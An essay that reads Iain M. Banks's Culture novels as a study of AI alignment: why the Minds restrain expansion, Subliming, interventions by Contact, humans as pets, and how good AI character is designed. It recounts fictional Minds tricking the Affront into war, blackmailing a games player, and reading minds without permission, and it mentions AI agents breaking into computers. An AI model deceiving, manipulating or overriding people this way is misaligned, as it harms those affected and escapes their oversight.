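The Culture is a society of about thirty trillion people, scattered thinly through our galaxy. It began when seven or eight humanlike species formed a loose federation. It has no money or laws, and nobody has to work. Its most powerful AIs, the Minds, run the starships and most of the large habitats, and one Mind can look after millions of people. People still fall in love, quarrel and play games, and most live for 350 to 400 years.

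Most of the singularity forecast has come true in the Culture. Banks (1994), in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, writes that AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for virtually all of its history. But the Minds don't take the last step of using their power to replace people or to turn the galaxy into more of themselves. Banks gave some reasons for this restraint in the essay, which the novelist Ken MacLeod posted online for him, and others in the novels.

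### Minds that like company

Banks thought people would probably build real AI if they survived long enough. He admitted it might refuse to have anything to do with them, but suggested its makers could design the software to make cooperation more likely. The Culture's designers set only very broad limits on its AIs, which want to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and which enjoy their own thinking. The people of the Culture need to feel useful, but in the AIs the desire for experience largely replaces that need.

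A Mind in *Excession* (1996) recalls that its duty was to get to know the people aboard and sympathise with them, and that it soon became fascinated by them. Minds gossip with one another about how their former passengers' love affairs and careers turned out. In the same novel, the ship *Sleeper Service* goes to great trouble to reunite a couple who parted forty years earlier, because it blames itself for what happened between them.

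Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, argues that the Minds look after people because they resemble people in having emotions, depending on physical bodies, using language and telling stories. These similarities explain how a Mind can understand a person, but not why it would be kind, since a con artist understands people too. Banks seems to have recognised that kindness therefore has to be part of the design. *Look to Windward* (2000) includes the point that if you are building something that could easily become much greater than you, it is not in your interest to make it loathe you.

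In *Excession*, Minds also spend their spare time in what they call Infinite Fun, inventing universes with different physical laws and exploring them. A mind that can do this has less reason to want our universe. But it still runs on a machine that somebody could switch off, so it has to keep some watch on the real world. A larger machine would presumably also allow richer universes, which would give Minds a motive to take more matter. Banks doesn't explain why this tempts them so little.

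### Why the Minds don't fill the galaxy

Banks's essay discusses expansion using the example of a Von Neumann machine, which builds copies of itself and could eventually turn the universe into nothing but copies. He asks, "where is the fun in that?" He argues that interest comes from what we don't yet know, so a uniform universe without surprises would be unbearable to "any self-respecting AI".

This argument is convincing for an AI that wants to be interested, as the Culture's do by design, but it doesn't apply to a machine that only wants paper clips and can't be bored. Banks accepts that such machines occasionally appear, probably by accident, and expects more rounded minds to defeat them by altering their software. So boredom explains why the Culture's Minds don't expand without limit, and policing by older minds explains why no other machine does, but the first superhuman machine on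 Earth would have no older minds to police it.

The needs of the Culture's people give the Minds little reason to seize matter. Most live in comfort on very little material. By Banks's figures, a planet the size of the Earth contains enough material for 1,500 Orbitals, huge ring-shaped habitats that can each house up to 50 billion people. Together they would have room for 75 trillion people, more than twice the Culture's population. The builders don't need to take planets apart, because the comets and asteroids in an ordinary solar system usually contain enough material for at least one Orbital. The population also grows slowly, because by custom each person gives birth to one child.

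One reader commenting on *the culture novels as a dystopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found this restraint baffling. Energy in the novels is practically free and the space between galaxies is empty, so the Culture could build there without disturbing anyone, but nobody does. The complaint is fair if it's better to have more people living good lives, but the Culture evidently doesn't think so.

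Banks says less about why the Minds don't become more intelligent at an ever faster rate. They do improve, but far too slowly for the intelligence explosion Good described. In *Excession* they joke that Minds from a few thousand years earlier deserve only a small *m*. In the essay, Banks says that the Culture understands the laws of physics quite comprehensively, which might suggest that its technology is near a limit, but he never says so. The novels therefore contain almost no argument against the claim that gains in intelligence would outrun the rising difficulty of research.

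### Subliming

Advanced civilisations in the novels can Sublime, which Jacobs (2009) describes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis) as opting out of the physical universe altogether. This resembles Smart's transcension hypothesis, but Banks never proposed it as a theory about the real universe.

Most civilisations that reached the Culture's level before it have gone. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, a people called the Gzilt, who once nearly joined the Culture, are about to Sublime together, and less advanced species have gathered to claim what they will leave behind. The Sublimed seldom take much further part in the galaxy's affairs. Subliming therefore keeps removing civilisations that might otherwise dominate the rest, which leaves room for younger ones.

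It also means that the Culture isn't typical. Suppose half of the civilisations at its level Sublime every thousand years. After nine thousand years, about the Culture's age in the essay, only one in 512 would remain. The rate is invented, but it shows how a visitor to Banks's galaxy would be misled about what superhuman minds usually want, since the visitor could meet only those unusually attached to the place.

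*Look to Windward* makes the same point about single machines. Various civilisations had tried to build AIs with none of their makers' consciousness, morality or values. Fetlińska recounts that these AIs, known as perfect AIs, decided to Sublime almost immediately. The Culture's own AIs instead reflect the "civilisational demeanour of their source species".

If this is right, a machine stays with us only because it has inherited some of our attachments, and those attachments also determine how it treats us. In Banks's galaxy, a superhuman AI free of all human prejudice would be no use to us, even if that freedom made it wise, because it would have left.

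The perfect AIs in Banks's novels are harmless because they have a better place to go, the Sublime. Without it, they would have to pursue their goals here, and the novels give no reason to think we would survive. Salib and Bostrom would expect a machine without human values to be more dangerous than these AIs, because it would still have reason to gather resources.

### Contact and Special Circumstances

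The Minds show less restraint towards other societies. Contact is the part of the Culture that finds and studies other civilisations and, if it thinks this wise, interacts with them. Its Special Circumstances section handles spying and other work that the rest of the Culture would rather not think about.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), blackmail pushes a champion games player called Gurgeh into a tournament that decides who will rule a cruel empire. He is part of a plan to bring the empire down. In *Excession*, some Minds trick a brutal species, the Affront, into attacking with stolen Culture warships, to create an excuse for a war that would end its cruelty. Other Minds oppose the plot. The Culture can also leave a world alone. In *The State of the Art* (1989), its agents visit Earth in 1977, argue about whether to help, and leave without revealing themselves.

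The case for meddling is that people are suffering and the Culture could help with little sacrifice. Banks openly gives it a less noble motive too. The Culture's citizens have ended hunger, disease and fear at home, and they would find a life of nothing but enjoyment slightly empty. Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful". People whose civilisation has just collapsed might reasonably resent that the Culture got involved partly to give its own citizens a sense of purpose.

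*Look to Windward* is about such a collapse. The Culture tries to wean a species called the Chelgrians from their caste system and sets off a terrible civil war. A review in Strange Horizons observes that neither good intentions nor the Minds' enormous intelligence can guarantee a good result. Even a Mind that was right nearly every time could do more harm than good. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 99 out of 100 interventions save 50 million lives each, while the other one starts a war that kills five billion. The successes would save 4.95 billion lives, slightly fewer than the war kills.

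The Culture's citizens disagree about this. Its ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, an expanding religious empire that posed no direct threat to the Culture. The Culture went on to fight a vast war, but the minority, called the Peace faction, declared itself neutral, and much of it never fully rejoined.

Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, recalls a friend who compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand. She said that if you release dogs of any breed there, their descendants will turn into the same universal dog within a couple of generations. If societies that meet the Culture change in the same way, the Culture is expanding through its way of life instead of its territory. Banks denies that this is the aim, writing in his essay that Contact tries to help other civilisations develop their own potential without turning them into miniature Cultures. The Culture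 could still spread this way unintentionally, since a society may copy a richer neighbour without any encouragement.

### Passengers, pets and parasites

Banks writes that the humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", because the ship doesn't need them, though even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen". Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, describes the Culture as an anarchist society in which intelligent machines do most of the work of running common affairs. Citizens can propose a referendum on anything, and every human and machine affected has one vote, but machines usually carry out and monitor the result.

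Another reader commenting on *the culture novels as a dystopia* thinks the novels make much more sense if the humans are pets. Like a family dog, they get comfort, kindness and medicine they could never have invented, but very little control over anything important. The reader's best evidence is a ship in *Excession* called the *Grey Area*, which reads people's minds without permission. The other Minds find this disgusting, shun the ship and give it an obscene nickname, but they don't stop it. People's privacy therefore depends on the Minds' good manners, because no law protects it.

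A third commenter adds an example from *The Player of Games*. The Minds designed Marain, the Culture's language, and expect it to shape how its speakers think. While Gurgeh is abroad speaking the empire's language, the drone accompanying him watches for changes in his values. This needn't be sinister, since parents also choose their children's first language and worry about the company they keep. But unlike children, who can judge what their parents did once they grow up, humans in the Culture will never be able to check a Mind's reasoning.

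One defender of the Culture has a good reply to the view that its humans are pets. He writes that if his life depended on beating Kasparov at chess, he would let a chess program choose the moves, and that a Culture in which humans made the final decisions would have lost the Idiran War. Unlike pets, people can also leave, though they lose access to the Culture's technology and Contact supervises where they go. Even murderers stay free, but they are offered treatment, and a robot called a slap-drone follows them for the rest of their lives to make sure they never kill again. Heath uses this to show how far technology has replaced criminal justice.

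In *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, describes a society held together by the Minds. He worries that people who live beside such beings, however well they are treated, are no longer the main characters in their own history. Whether this matters more than four healthy centuries and an end to poverty is a question of values on which reasonable people will differ. Daily life in the Culture is recognisable and most people seem quite content, but they no longer decide where their civilisation is going, and they can't follow the thoughts of those who do. Much of what Vinge meant by the end of the human era has therefore happened there.

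### Whether makers can choose

Banks attributes the machines' restraint to the character their makers give them. His explanation therefore predicts a good outcome only if makers can choose that character and make it last. Salib's argument depends on nobody yet knowing how to do this.

The Culture has a partial answer to the problem of making good character last. Banks writes that a small number of its AIs turn out with personality problems, and that the Culture offers them redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. If one new Mind in twenty had bad values, a thousand would include about 50 bad ones, which the other 950 could contain. This works if the faults are independent, but if all thousand shared the same hidden design flaw, there would be no sound majority to notice it.

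It also requires the first Minds to have been sound. *the culture novels as a dystopia* argues that the values of the founding Minds must have been locked in, and that even these superhuman minds haven't solved alignment. A commenter replied that any civilisation needs some fixed values to avoid breaking apart, and that the Minds can probably align systems less intelligent than themselves, though perhaps not their equals. Neither can settle the matter from the text, because Banks leaves out the Culture's beginning. He says in the essay that its formation was much more troubled than its later manner suggests, and too complicated to explain there. Yet that was when people of ordinary intelligence had to get the character of a superior machine right, which is the problem developers face now.

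An AI that reflects its makers is also only as good as they are. A cruel civilisation that followed the advice in *Look to Windward* might get Minds that were loyal to it and cruel to everyone else. Banks thought that our history was "arguably, not encouraging", and that humans might never manage anything like the Culture.

Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are very far from perfect AIs in Banks's sense. If he is right, that gives them some chance of caring about us. But the writing contains our cruelty as well as our kindness, and the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 had learned from it too. *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to*, a post by Kattullus on the forum MetaFilter, quotes a 2010 interview in which Banks hoped that we might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". It is easy to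 see where the extra intelligence would come from, but the extra decency would have to come from our ideals, which are better than our behaviour. Developers would need a way to make a machine learn the ideals without the behaviour.
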